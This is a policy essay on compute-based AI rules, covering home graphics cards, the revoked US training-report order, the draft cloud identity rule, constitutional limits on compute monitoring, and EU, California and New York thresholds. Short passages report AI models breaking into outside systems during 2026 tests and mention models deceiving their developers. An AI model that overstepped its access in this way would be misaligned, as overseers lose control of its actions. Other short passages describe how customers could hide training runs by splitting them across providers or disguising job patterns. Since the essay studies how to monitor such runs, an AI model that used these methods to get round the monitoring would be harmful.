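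Supporters of a halt propose slowing algorithmic progress. Researchers test many ideas in large experiments, so a ban on large runs would itself delay progress. If a threefold gain took four years instead of one, the threshold that starts at 10^26 would take about 20 years to reach the card. Governments could also stop companies from investing in more efficient training, or stop chips from improving. Critics reply that small experiments are enough to find many improvements, so a government would have to restrict what researchers study and publish, even if it left home computers unregulated.

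### Pooled machines, memory and downloaded models

People can pool their cards, so home computers could reach the threshold sooner than a calculation for one card suggests. In principle, 40,000 owners of today's best gaming card could together complete a run of 10^26 operations in a year. If the threshold stays fixed, the wait drops from 40 years for a single card to 14 years for a group of 1,000.

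In practice, memory limits what a home computer can train. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word), and a common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model of about 900 billion parameters. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or nearly 15 terabytes in total, and an RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes. Even the largest run the card could finish in a year would need more than twice its memory. Software can move some of the data to the computer's main memory, but this slows training.

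The other obstacle is slow networks. Cards in different homes have to exchange results over connections thousands of times slower than those inside a data centre. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect showed that machines can exchange results less often when it trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens using computers on three continents. By the six-operations rule, the training took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which exceeds the draft treaty's monitoring threshold but is less than a thousandth of 10^26. Those computers used H100s in data centres, so the project is better evidence that small data centres can train a model together than that households can.

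If households did combine their computers, the threshold would apply to the joint project. A regulator could put the duty on the organiser, if it could find one, and leave the participants alone. Otherwise, it would have to look for the individual machines.

Most people who want a capable model at home can download one instead of training it. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) describes Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 closing in on American frontier models released only months before. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 64 billion even at four bits each. Smaller open-weight models fit, and Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming card could run models as good as the best models from six to twelve months earlier.

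A training threshold can stop a developer before it publishes a model, but it cannot keep a published model out of homes. A government that wanted to do that would need rules about downloading, inference or home hardware. If open-weight developers kept up their pace, then within about a year of a dangerous model reaching the frontier, the government would have to decide whether to adopt such rules. That is much sooner than any date in the two tables.

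### Which rules would come home

The fear that exponential hardware growth will bring home computers under today's thresholds is weakest for a duty to report training runs above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Such a duty will cover many more companies' models within a few years, but at these growth rates, no single gaming card could complete a covered run within a year until the mid-2040s. The fear is stronger for low fixed thresholds, such as 10^22 FLOP or 16 H100s, which enthusiasts could reach within a decade. The limit on home teraflops that Muffett predicts would also be a low threshold, but a legislature would have to choose it deliberately, because a rule about 10^26 FLOP training runs would not restrict owning a gaming card, however fast the card became.

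This argument is strongest against a ban on a given ability, where the computing threshold must fall as algorithms improve. Starting with a high threshold delays the point at which a home graphics card reaches it by only a few years, because each tenfold increase adds less than two years if algorithms improve threefold annually.

The exemption for small-scale computing that Sastry and colleagues propose could keep the thresholds from reaching home computers. Exempting home computers from a reporting rule has almost no downside. But if a ban's threshold tracks models' abilities, the same exemption would, within about a decade, let people lawfully train models at home that the ban forbids in a data centre.

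## US reporting rules for AI training and cloud customers

The 10^26 FLOP threshold comes from a US reporting requirement that President Biden created in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The requirement lasted less than fifteen months, until President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office. While the order was in force, the Commerce Department proposed a companion rule for cloud providers. That rule would have affected far more people, because providers would have had to start by identifying every customer, however little computing power they rented.

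### What developers and cluster owners had to report

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies that were training a powerful general-purpose model, or intended to, to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's parameters, how they protected those parameters from theft, and how the model performed in safety tests. These included tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain. The section also required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster, including private individuals, to report its location and total computing power.

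| What had to be reported | Threshold | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10^26 operations | About 38,000 for 90 days |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | About 38 for 90 days |
| Holding a cluster in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | 10^20 operations per second | About 100,000 |

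The training figures assume the chips do useful work at 34 percent of their top 16-bit speed. The cluster figure uses the full speed because the order counted theoretical capacity.

No household comes near the first or third threshold. A person would need about 500,000 of today's best gaming cards in one building to own a reportable cluster. The biological threshold is so much lower that a university laboratory could already reach it, and a single gaming card would do so in 8 to 14 years at the growth rates assumed earlier. All three figures were provisional, because the order instructed Commerce to write its own definitions and update them regularly. The order set no minimum for the thresholds.

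Biden required these reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argues that he exceeded his authority, because the Act defines national defence narrowly and earlier presidents had used it for shortages and production crises. The objection also matters for civil liberties, because if a president can demand regular reports from an industry under a production law, Congress never has to vote on who must report or at what threshold.

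The duties on cloud providers were based on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives a president powers over foreign threats during a declared emergency. They relied on the emergency President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity.

Trump revoked the entire order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

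### The cloud rule, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the renamed Commerce Department office that had once set the MTOPS limits, drafted the cloud rule. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined an identity check on customers with a report on foreign customers who trained large AI models. Trump had ordered the identity check in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers and abandoning them before investigators arrived, and Biden later added the reporting requirement.

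The rule covered any American company that rented out processing, storage or networking, including resellers, free trials, small virtual servers and proxy services. A provider would have had to do the following:

1. Collect each prospective customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the internet (IP) addresses from which the customer used the account.
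2. Work out which customers were foreign. For a company, this meant identifying the people who owned at least 25 percent of it or exercised substantial control.
3. Verify the identity of the foreign customers and owners, by documents or by other means, and decide when to refuse or close an account if verification failed.
4. Keep the verification records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.
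5. Require foreign resellers to run the same checks, and drop any that did not.
6. Report to Commerce, within 15 days, any deal with a foreign person that could result in the training of a covered AI model.

Only the last step concerned AI or had a size limit. Americans did not have to prove who they were, but they still had to provide the details in the first step, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign until it has asked everyone. The bureau invited comments on whether providers should have to delete the data of customers who turned out to be American, but the draft did not require it. The bureau also observed that many providers already collected this information. That is a fair point about the cost to business, but it is less comforting to customers, because a legal requirement would prevent providers from choosing to stop.

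The training report had to include the customer's payment details, such as credit card numbers or cryptocurrency wallets, and the date and time of each access to the account. It also had to give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, the measures protecting the finished model, and any serious security breaches in the previous four years. Commerce could then request more information about anything that raised a national security concern, with another 15 days to answer. The draft did not limit what such a request could cover.

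A provider that broke the rule risked a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations carried up to 20 years in prison. The Secretary of Commerce could also forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for people in a particular country, if they made a practice of using American servers for attacks. Each ban or restriction would have expired after 365 days unless the Secretary published a finding that it was still necessary. The identity checks and training reports had no expiry date.

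### How a test of capabilities leads to content

The sixth step applied to large models whose capabilities could help with cyberattacks. The draft's examples included finding software flaws, tricking people into giving up secrets, and producing misinformation, some of which almost any capable chatbot can do.

A cloud provider can count a customer's chips without knowing what the customer is making. To judge whether a model will be good at finding software flaws, the provider would have to test the model or at least look at the training data and code. In *Compute Monitoring*, a legal analysis in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) argues that the draft therefore went further than rules based on compute alone, because compliance could involve a customer's data and model as well as the amount of computing.

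The text also allows a milder reading, in which a model would count only if it met technical conditions that Commerce would publish, and those could include a simple compute figure. Executive Order 14110 set an interim threshold of a training run above 10^26 operations on a cluster above the reporting threshold. A rule based only on compute would not have required providers to look at their customers' files.

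The draft left the final conditions open, and its definition of knowledge encouraged providers to check what their customers were doing. A provider "knew" of a reportable run if it was aware of a high probability that one was happening, and deliberately avoiding the facts counted as awareness. In one of the bureau's worked examples, an American company is training a model for a foreign client when "new insights about the model's capabilities" make an ordinary contract reportable. That company can see the model because it does the training itself, but a provider that only rents out machines cannot. Facing a penalty of twice the contract's value, such a provider might decide it was safer to check.

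Several experts supported the aim of the proposals but doubted the methods. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that several defects would make the proposals ineffective. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity check but advised against the training reports until allies adopted similar rules. Without such rules abroad, a foreign developer that wanted to hide its work could rent computing power elsewhere.

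### From reports on training to early access

The cloud rule apparently never took effect. FR Tracker, a site that matches proposed federal rules with final ones, lists no final version in its entry *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The revocation of Biden's order removed the instruction to require training reports. The identity check rested on Trump's 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect, so a later administration could revive the check without new legislation.

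Federal interest in reporting continued. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025), which directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would override conflicting state laws.

Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, contains no compute threshold, according to the full text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Instead, officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.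 An earlier outline had allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The 2026 order protects cloud customers better than the 2024 draft did. Government experts test a model with its developer's agreement, and no cloud provider has to examine anyone's work. However, the order's threshold is classified, so the public cannot check it. The earlier threshold of 10^26 FLOP was public, so anyone could work out whether it covered them, and the public would have known if Commerce had lowered it. Under the 2026 order, officials could extend the designation to much weaker models without the public knowing, although this matters less while participation is voluntary.

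### Estimating a training run from the bill

A compulsory rule could avoid exposing customers' code and data if cloud providers could recognise large training runs from records they already keep. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, think this is largely feasible. Providers keep billing records, and they monitor power consumption and the traffic between machines to maintain their equipment. Some also record how heavily each chip and its memory are used. Providers do not normally retain or inspect the customer's code and data.

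The first step is to estimate size:

**operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × seconds in use × share of top speed achieved**

A provider can take the first three quantities from its invoices and the chip's specifications. Setting the last one to 100 percent gives an upper limit on everything the customer could have computed, and therefore on any single training run. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days cannot exceed 8 × 10^24 operations, about a twelfth of the 2023 threshold, so the provider can rule that customer out without looking at what the machines did.

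Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent of their top speed. Using Nvidia's listed 16-bit speed lowers the estimate to about 38,000. Either way, very few customers remain after this step.

For those few, the next step is to distinguish training from inference and other work. A frontier training run stands out because its internet traffic is light, it keeps tens of thousands of chips almost constantly busy, and the chips communicate with each other in regular patterns. A provider could write rules based on these signs or train software to recognise them. It could also ask customers to declare what they are doing and check their answers against the readings.

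The evidence that software can reliably distinguish training from inference is promising but indirect. In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers on records from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. The classifiers identified which of ten types of AI model a job involved with 95 percent accuracy, but that is a different task. Heim and colleagues add that the researchers mostly generated the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, so results in a commercial data centre could be worse.

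Even 95 percent accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are reportable, and the software is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. The software would correctly flag nine or ten jobs and wrongly flag about 50, so about five out of six reports to the government would concern customers whose jobs were not reportable. Checking invoices first would remove most of these errors, because it would leave fewer jobs for the software to classify.

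Customers who want to hide a training run can hardly falsify the number of chips they rent, but they can divide the work among several providers or accounts, much as money launderers split up bank deposits. To catch them, regulators would need to combine records from different companies, which would create a central file on who computes what. Customers could also alter the pattern of a job to make it look like something else, though this would probably slow it down.

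Heim and colleagues reject giving providers direct access to customers' code and data. To check facts that usage records cannot show, such as whether a developer trained on a particular dataset, they suggest confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of the chip without exposing it to the data centre's owner. A customer could use it to prove one fact about a job and reveal nothing else, but nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use when they wrote.

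Their proposals would still widen the 2023 scheme considerably. They suggest checking the identity of American as well as foreign frontier developers, giving some attention to computing below the threshold, and letting providers cut off customers who break the rules. They also want regulators to keep reviewing the threshold as algorithms improve. They would apply these measures only to customers working at frontier scale, whereas the identity check in the cloud rule is general. Providers' records are not limited in this way, since a provider holds the same kinds of invoice for a student as for OpenAI.

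### When a cloud provider searches for the government

The US Constitution might limit compute monitoring. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires officials to get a warrant, and the First Amendment protects both the right to speak and the right not to. Lu examines what each would mean for such monitoring.

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. If a company searches a customer's files for its own reasons and gives officials what it finds, they can generally use it. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, it becomes the government's agent, and its search must meet the same standards as a police search. The Supreme Court has given no clear test for this, so the federal appeals courts have devised their own. Some ask whether officials knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help them or to serve its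 own ends. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits treat the company as an agent if it performed a public function, acted under government compulsion or cooperated with officials.

Most of the relevant cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images if they find them, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit therefore held that Google was not a government agent when it compared customers' files with the digital fingerprints of known images. Other courts have accepted a company's unsupported statement that it searched for business reasons.

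Lu concludes that the 2024 cloud rule would have passed this test, because it required providers to report training they knew about without ordering them to monitor anyone. An order to inspect models or training data would be different. There is no public sign that the big cloud companies examine what their customers train, so they could hardly claim they would have done it anyway. Their best argument would be that their terms of use already forbid illegal and harmful activity, which gives them their own reason to check.

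The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have held that officials went beyond the company's private search when they opened material that its software had flagged but no employee had viewed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits reached the opposite result in similar cases. A classifier that flags suspicious training runs would raise the same dispute if officials then examined the cloud customer's data without a warrant.

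### Encrypted data, and records that the provider holds

Government access to data is a search when it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. The person must actually expect privacy, and society must regard that expectation as reasonable. Customers who encrypt their data meet the first condition easily. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential computing and let customers keep their own encryption keys.

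The second condition is harder. Many scholars compare encryption to a locked container, which the law protects, and a few lower courts have reasoned similarly. Orin Kerr, a leading Fourth Amendment scholar, disagreed in a 2001 article, arguing that encryption is more like writing in code or a foreign language. Courts have not treated translation as a search, he reasoned, so deciphering a message should not count as one either. Lu sides with Kerr's critics, who reply that encryption does work like a lock, because an outsider can learn a language but cannot realistically guess a modern key.

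Lu also relies on Supreme Court decisions about technology since Kerr wrote. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court held that police need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, because a phone holds so much private information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it protected the location records that phone companies collect, partly because people can hardly live without a phone and phones create the records automatically. Lu argues that cloud storage holds even more private information, and that customers who choose encryption show more plainly that they want privacy.

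The comparison is persuasive for a person's medical files or private letters but weaker for a company's training data, because both decisions depended on how much the records reveal about an individual's life. Lu acknowledges that training data may look less personal than a browsing history, though it often contains health or financial details about people who have never heard of the company. The analysis also does not address whether foreign customers, the only ones whose AI training the cloud rule covered, have Fourth Amendment rights.

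Usage records have much less protection. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this to the telephone numbers a person dials, because the phone company records them for its own business purposes. The Court distinguished these numbers from the conversation itself. Lower courts have since treated IP addresses and the addresses on emails the same way. Lu expects them to extend this to usage logs and the amount of compute a customer buys.

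*Carpenter* made an exception to the third-party doctrine for phone location records, and a customer could try to extend it to a detailed log of every access to an account. That argument currently looks unlikely to succeed. In 2021 the Seventh Circuit distinguished IP data from phone location data because users must do something to generate IP data.

Courts disagree about whether customers also give up protection for their content by agreeing to a provider's terms of service. A federal court in California held in 2020 that a Microsoft customer had consented to scans of his files by accepting terms that allowed them. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit found that customers kept their expectation of privacy in emails even though the terms gave the provider a right of access. Kerr, who is sceptical about encryption, thinks that terms of service should not count as consent.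 The current terms of the three big cloud companies leave customers in control of their data and do not announce monitoring for the police. But the companies write these terms themselves, and under the California court's reasoning, they could remove much of the protection that Lu describes by adding a few sentences.

### Compelled reports and forced decryption

The First Amendment claims belong mainly to the providers, who could object that a reporting rule forces them to speak. Courts are lenient towards rules that compel commercial speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, provided the requirement is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

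A customer's name, payment details and number of operations would easily qualify as purely factual. National security is a substantial interest, and Lu expects judges to defer to the government on whether the reports would do much to protect it. But to report whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have to decide what counts as malicious and predict what an unfinished model will be able to do. A court could well find that such a judgement is not purely factual and apply a more demanding test. The capability language in the cloud rule was therefore vulnerable under the First Amendment, even if providers never opened customers' files.

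The cases Lu uses here mostly involve statements to the public, such as health warnings on products. A confidential report to a regulator should be even easier to defend, because it doesn't put an unwanted message in front of customers.

If customers hold their own encryption keys, a provider cannot hand over readable data unless it builds a way around its own security. In 2016 the FBI asked Apple to do something similar for a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, and the FBI then paid a private firm to break into the phone (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, 2024). This left open the legal question of whether the government can compel such help.

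Lu argues that a general order requiring cloud companies to build backdoors, or secret entrances for governments, would be compelled speech. Courts have treated some software as expression since the encryption cases of the 1990s, and cloud companies publicly promise not to build backdoors, so the order would force them to write code that contradicts their own statements. It would then face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Lu expects it to fail because it would expose every customer's data to find a handful of dangerous projects, and the people behind those projects could encrypt their work again with their own tools.

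The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. Other scholars reply that code that only performs a function expresses nothing, and a judge could see a decryption tool as engineering that the government has ordered, like a safety valve. Lu answers that the code both does a job and expresses a view on privacy. If courts rejected Lu's answer, customers would still have their Fourth Amendment claim, but providers would lose their best objection to building the tool.

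### Two invented orders

If Congress required cloud providers to report each American customer's name and chip-hours to the government every month, courts would probably uphold the requirement, according to Lu's analysis. The data are the provider's own business records, so the third-party doctrine applies, and they are plain facts under *Zauderer*.

Under that reasoning, the constitutional answer would be much the same whether the order covered a company that rents 50,000 chips or a student who rents one for an afternoon. But a very broad order would burden providers more, and years of detailed records on private individuals would give a judge more reason to extend *Carpenter*. Otherwise the Constitution sets no compute threshold, so customers who rent small amounts would have to rely on Congress to set one by law.

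An order to hand over the training data of every customer whose run exceeds 10^26 operations would probably fail without a warrant, even though it would affect only a few large companies. The provider would be searching on the government's orders for material it does not otherwise examine, and the customer would have a strong claim to privacy if the data was encrypted. If the customer also held the keys, the provider could object to writing a decryption tool. A warrant naming one customer, based on evidence of a crime, would resolve most Fourth Amendment objections, and the cloud companies already say they answer valid court orders.

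The constitutional line therefore probably falls between usage records and content, with opinions about a model's capabilities in dispute. Much of this is still prediction. As of autumn 2025, Lu found that courts had not settled whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in encrypted cloud data, and the Supreme Court had not decided whether encryption by itself brings Fourth Amendment protection. It was also unclear how the rulings on terms of service apply to companies that rent out computing power.

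People who compute at home have more privacy than cloud customers because no provider holds records of their chip-hours. The Supreme Court has also given the home special protection. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it held that police conducted a search when they pointed a thermal camera at a house, and the same reasoning should apply to officials looking for heat from a rack of graphics cards. To learn how many chip-hours were used in a private house, the government would need a report from the owner, a warrant, or hardware that reports the figure automatically.

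## Training thresholds in force in the EU, California and New York

The federal duty to report large training runs ended in January 2025, but three other laws use training compute to determine which AI developers have duties. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26. The EU and California laws are in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a framework similar to California's, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53 and similar laws.

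| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Above 10^26, by definition | Above 10^26, by definition |
| Revenue test | None | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | Heavier duties above $500 million a year |
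| Highest fine | 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can change the figure | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature | The legislature |

### What each law requires

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from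 a scientific panel.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, summarises the duties of a developer whose model will cross the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross it, then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports. A developer that keeps a model in-house may still have these duties, because the Act can also cover models that a company never releases, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

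In the two American states, the threshold is part of a definition, so officials cannot designate a smaller model. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report on its intended uses and restrictions when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish whistleblowers. Those with revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of such models.

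Only these larger developers face the civil fines, so a company with little revenue that trained such a model would have duties but would face no fine for ignoring them.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Reportable incidents mostly involve actual death or injury, or harm on that scale. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Anthropic therefore probably had no duty under SB 53 to report its models' break-ins of 2026, since there is no sign that they injured anyone or did damage on that scale, and the company found no concealment.

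New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions and most of its duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing the statement, but they do not need approval.

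### Four developers under the three laws

If a company has more than $500 million in annual revenue and trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, it has the full set of duties in all three jurisdictions. The laws differ for models just behind the frontier. Erben and colleagues calculate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. This is nearly four times the EU threshold but well below those in California and New York.

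A university group training a model with 10^24 FLOP has none of the duties described above. New York exempts accredited universities in the state for academic research, whatever the size of the model. California has no such exemption, but its threshold of 10^26 FLOP is far beyond an academic budget. The EU exempts models made solely for scientific research. If the group supplied its model commercially, however, it could have lighter EU duties, such as publishing a summary of its training data. Those duties apply to general-purpose models, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

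Under the same EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A start-up that adapted the model to legal work using eight H100s for a week, at 40 percent of their top speed, would use about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The threshold is more than 6,000 times that amount.

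If a start-up adapts an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the California and New York laws count the original training run towards the adapted model's total, so the result is still a "frontier model". But both laws define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. The natural reading of this definition excludes a start-up that added only a little.

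None of the three laws applies to a hobbyist with a gaming card. Today's best gaming card would need about 40 years to reach even the threshold of 10^23 operations in the EU guidelines, and the duties apply only to people who supply models in the course of commercial activity.

### Moving the threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it makes itself but which Parliament or the Council can block within three months. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but does not specify whether the threshold should fall, to keep covering models of a given ability, or rise, to cover only the most advanced ones.

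Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they think the rule works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They suggest two ways of keeping it up to date:

- The regulator could review the threshold twice a year, looking at how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how far algorithms have become more efficient.
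- A formula could tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size. With Grok 4 as the largest run, that gives 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of what they recommend. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the formula would pass 10^26 about five months later.

A formula would spare officials repeated decisions. But developers planning a training run could not be sure whether it would exceed the threshold, because the threshold would depend on the size of rivals' runs, which companies often keep secret.

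The Commission has so far not changed the threshold. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but in April the Commission had still not committed to one, Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The Digital Omnibus, the main 2026 amendment to the AI Act, did not change the threshold either.

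California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the compute and revenue definitions. Under SB 53, the department is to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. In New York, the office that runs the scheme will report each year from 2028 and may suggest changes. It can also add reporting requirements by regulation, but the Act does not appear to let it change the 10^26 threshold. Lowering the threshold in either state would therefore require a public vote in the legislature, whereas EU officials could lower theirs unless Parliament or the Council objected.

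### How well compute tracks risk

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, argued against such thresholds in the spring of 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Banking law can sort banks by size because banks generally want to grow. But compute is a cost, so AI developers already want to use less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason. Ball cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. Governments can raise the threshold along with the frontier, but smaller firms will soon reach the same abilities without any oversight. They can also leave the threshold where it is, but they will end up regulating much of the industry.

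Defenders of compute thresholds agree that compute is a crude measure. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo and colleagues call it a filter that should trigger closer scrutiny, and they want a mechanism for updating it. They favor it because a developer can estimate compute before training, and because a high threshold spares small companies, universities and individuals. Transformer argues that a regulator that ignored compute and measured dangerous abilities directly would have to test every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. Other filters, such as the number of users, can't be applied until after release.

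Ball predicted that fixed thresholds would age quickly, and they have. The EU threshold already covered 33 known models by about the middle of 2025, and Bertuzzi writes that tens of models were expected to pass it within months of April 2026. The incentive to use less compute has had less effect than Ball expected. Developers have become more efficient, but Erben and colleagues observe that they have tended to use the gains to train larger models, and the biggest training runs have kept growing.

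DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, is a good counterexample for critics of the thresholds. Van der Geest (2025) argues in *Bigger Might Not Be Better* that it performed about as well as leading American models with far less compute. R1's base model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the six-operations rule gives a rough estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues put the later training, which taught the model to reason, at about 20 percent of the budget, which brings the total to around 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than half the EU threshold and about a twenty-fifth of the American one.

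The Commission could designate such a model anyway, but California and New York could not. Lowering their threshold far enough to cover R1 would also cover dozens of weaker models. Reasoning models gain some of their ability by computing for longer as they answer, and none of the three thresholds counts that computation. Erben and colleagues also warn that developers may keep improving old models through additional training that uses little compute. If that became the main source of progress, no threshold would separate advanced models from ordinary ones.

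The security incidents of 2026 give the defenders some support, because the models that got into outside systems during tests came from the kind of developer these laws target. The incidents also weaken Ball's claim that rules for the largest companies would add little because those companies already take safety seriously. But the attackers Britain's cyber agency described in November relied partly on cheap open models, and a training threshold does nothing about copies already in circulation. A high threshold therefore seems more useful for identifying the companies where new dangers first appear than for tracking those dangers as they spread.

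Van der Geest also objects that small systems can do great harm. The Dutch tax agency used a simple algorithm to look for benefit fraud, and it wrongly flagged many people from minorities and low-income families. Some were separated from their children, and some killed themselves. No compute threshold would have covered that system, but the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, including decisions about public benefits, that apply to systems of any size. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. For those sixteen months, the EU is enforcing its rules on the largest models but not yet those on systems like the Dutch one, which partly supports van der Geest's complaint about priorities.

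In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Such rules would follow risk more closely than compute thresholds do, but someone would have to examine the models. Estimating compute doesn't require that, which is a good privacy reason to keep compute as the first filter.

### How far the laws reach into computing

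The three laws regulate what developers do with their own models. None of them requires a count of chips, makes cloud providers identify their customers or limits what hardware anyone may own. On the ladder of intrusion, New York's ownership statement resembles the second rung, although it identifies the developers themselves rather than people who buy or rent computing power. The EU's law goes higher. Developers must tell the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, which is a simple usage record, and the Commission can examine the model itself, which counts as content. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, which belongs on the top rung. The two states mostly receive summaries, and developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish.

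Enforcement could lead the EU to collect more information about other people's computing. To check a declared compute total, Erben and colleagues would compare an estimate based on the chips used with one based on the model's size and training data. The two usually agree to within a factor of two. Finding undeclared training runs is harder. Their options include customer identity checks at cloud providers and a database of large computing clusters, which would add the two lowest rungs. They say it is unclear whether the AI Act authorizes identity checks or access to cloud providers' data, and a check on every customer would also have to contend with EU case law on blanket data retention. They also suggest whistleblower protections, which California already has and which require no customer records.

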